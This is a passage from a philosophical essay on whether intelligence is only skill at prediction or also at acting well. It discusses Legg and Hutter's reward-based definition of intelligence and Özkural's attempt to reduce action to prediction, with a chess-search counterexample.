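The forecaster's top score counts against the definition only if intelligence includes acting well. The defender's best reply is that intelligence is only skill at finding out what is true or likely, and that what an agent wants is a separate matter.

We often make this distinction in ordinary life. A kind doctor and a poisoner may be equally intelligent, and an analyst who gives brilliant advice isn't less intelligent if her clients ignore it. A measure based on rewards can also reflect motivation as well as ability, so an agent that understands an environment perfectly but doesn't care about its rewards may get a low score.

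Legg and Hutter give an example in which the intelligent choice is not the successful one. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. By the thirteenth note, saying yes has always earned the money, so an intelligent player says yes again, and the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player might have missed the pattern, said no and survived. Legg and Hutter conclude that what matters is choosing the actions most likely to succeed, given what one knows. A defender of the proposal can add that judging what is likely to succeed is a kind of prediction.

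Özkural goes further and reduces action to prediction. His agent turns its history into questions and answers. Each question describes what happened up to some point and what the agent did next, and each answer is the total reward that followed. Once it has learnt to answer these questions, the agent predicts the total reward for each available action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Picking the largest number from a list takes no intelligence, so Özkural concludes that the intelligence comes from the prediction.

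This is a good argument when the list is short and the agent's past is a reliable guide. But a novice chess player has only seen what happens when she follows each move with bad ones. She could predict those results perfectly and still not know which moves would be good if she followed them up well. To find out, she has to consider combinations she has never played. With five options at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences, and picking the best one is no longer trivial. Özkural himself describes a design in which one module finds the best model of the world and another searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

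A defender could reasonably say that this search is also an epistemic skill, since the player is finding out what would happen if she made different moves. But her model error can't measure this skill. She already knows the rules, so her model of how each move changes the board is perfect before she starts. The inference gap could measure her progress if it covered her beliefs about which plans would work. But whether a plan works depends on a goal, so the tester would have to specify goals after all.

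A definition can include goals without favouring any particular ones. Legg and Hutter's does this by adding up an agent's performance across environments with many different rewards. The doctor and the poisoner want opposite things, but both can work out how to get what they want, an ability the forecaster lacks, however accurate.
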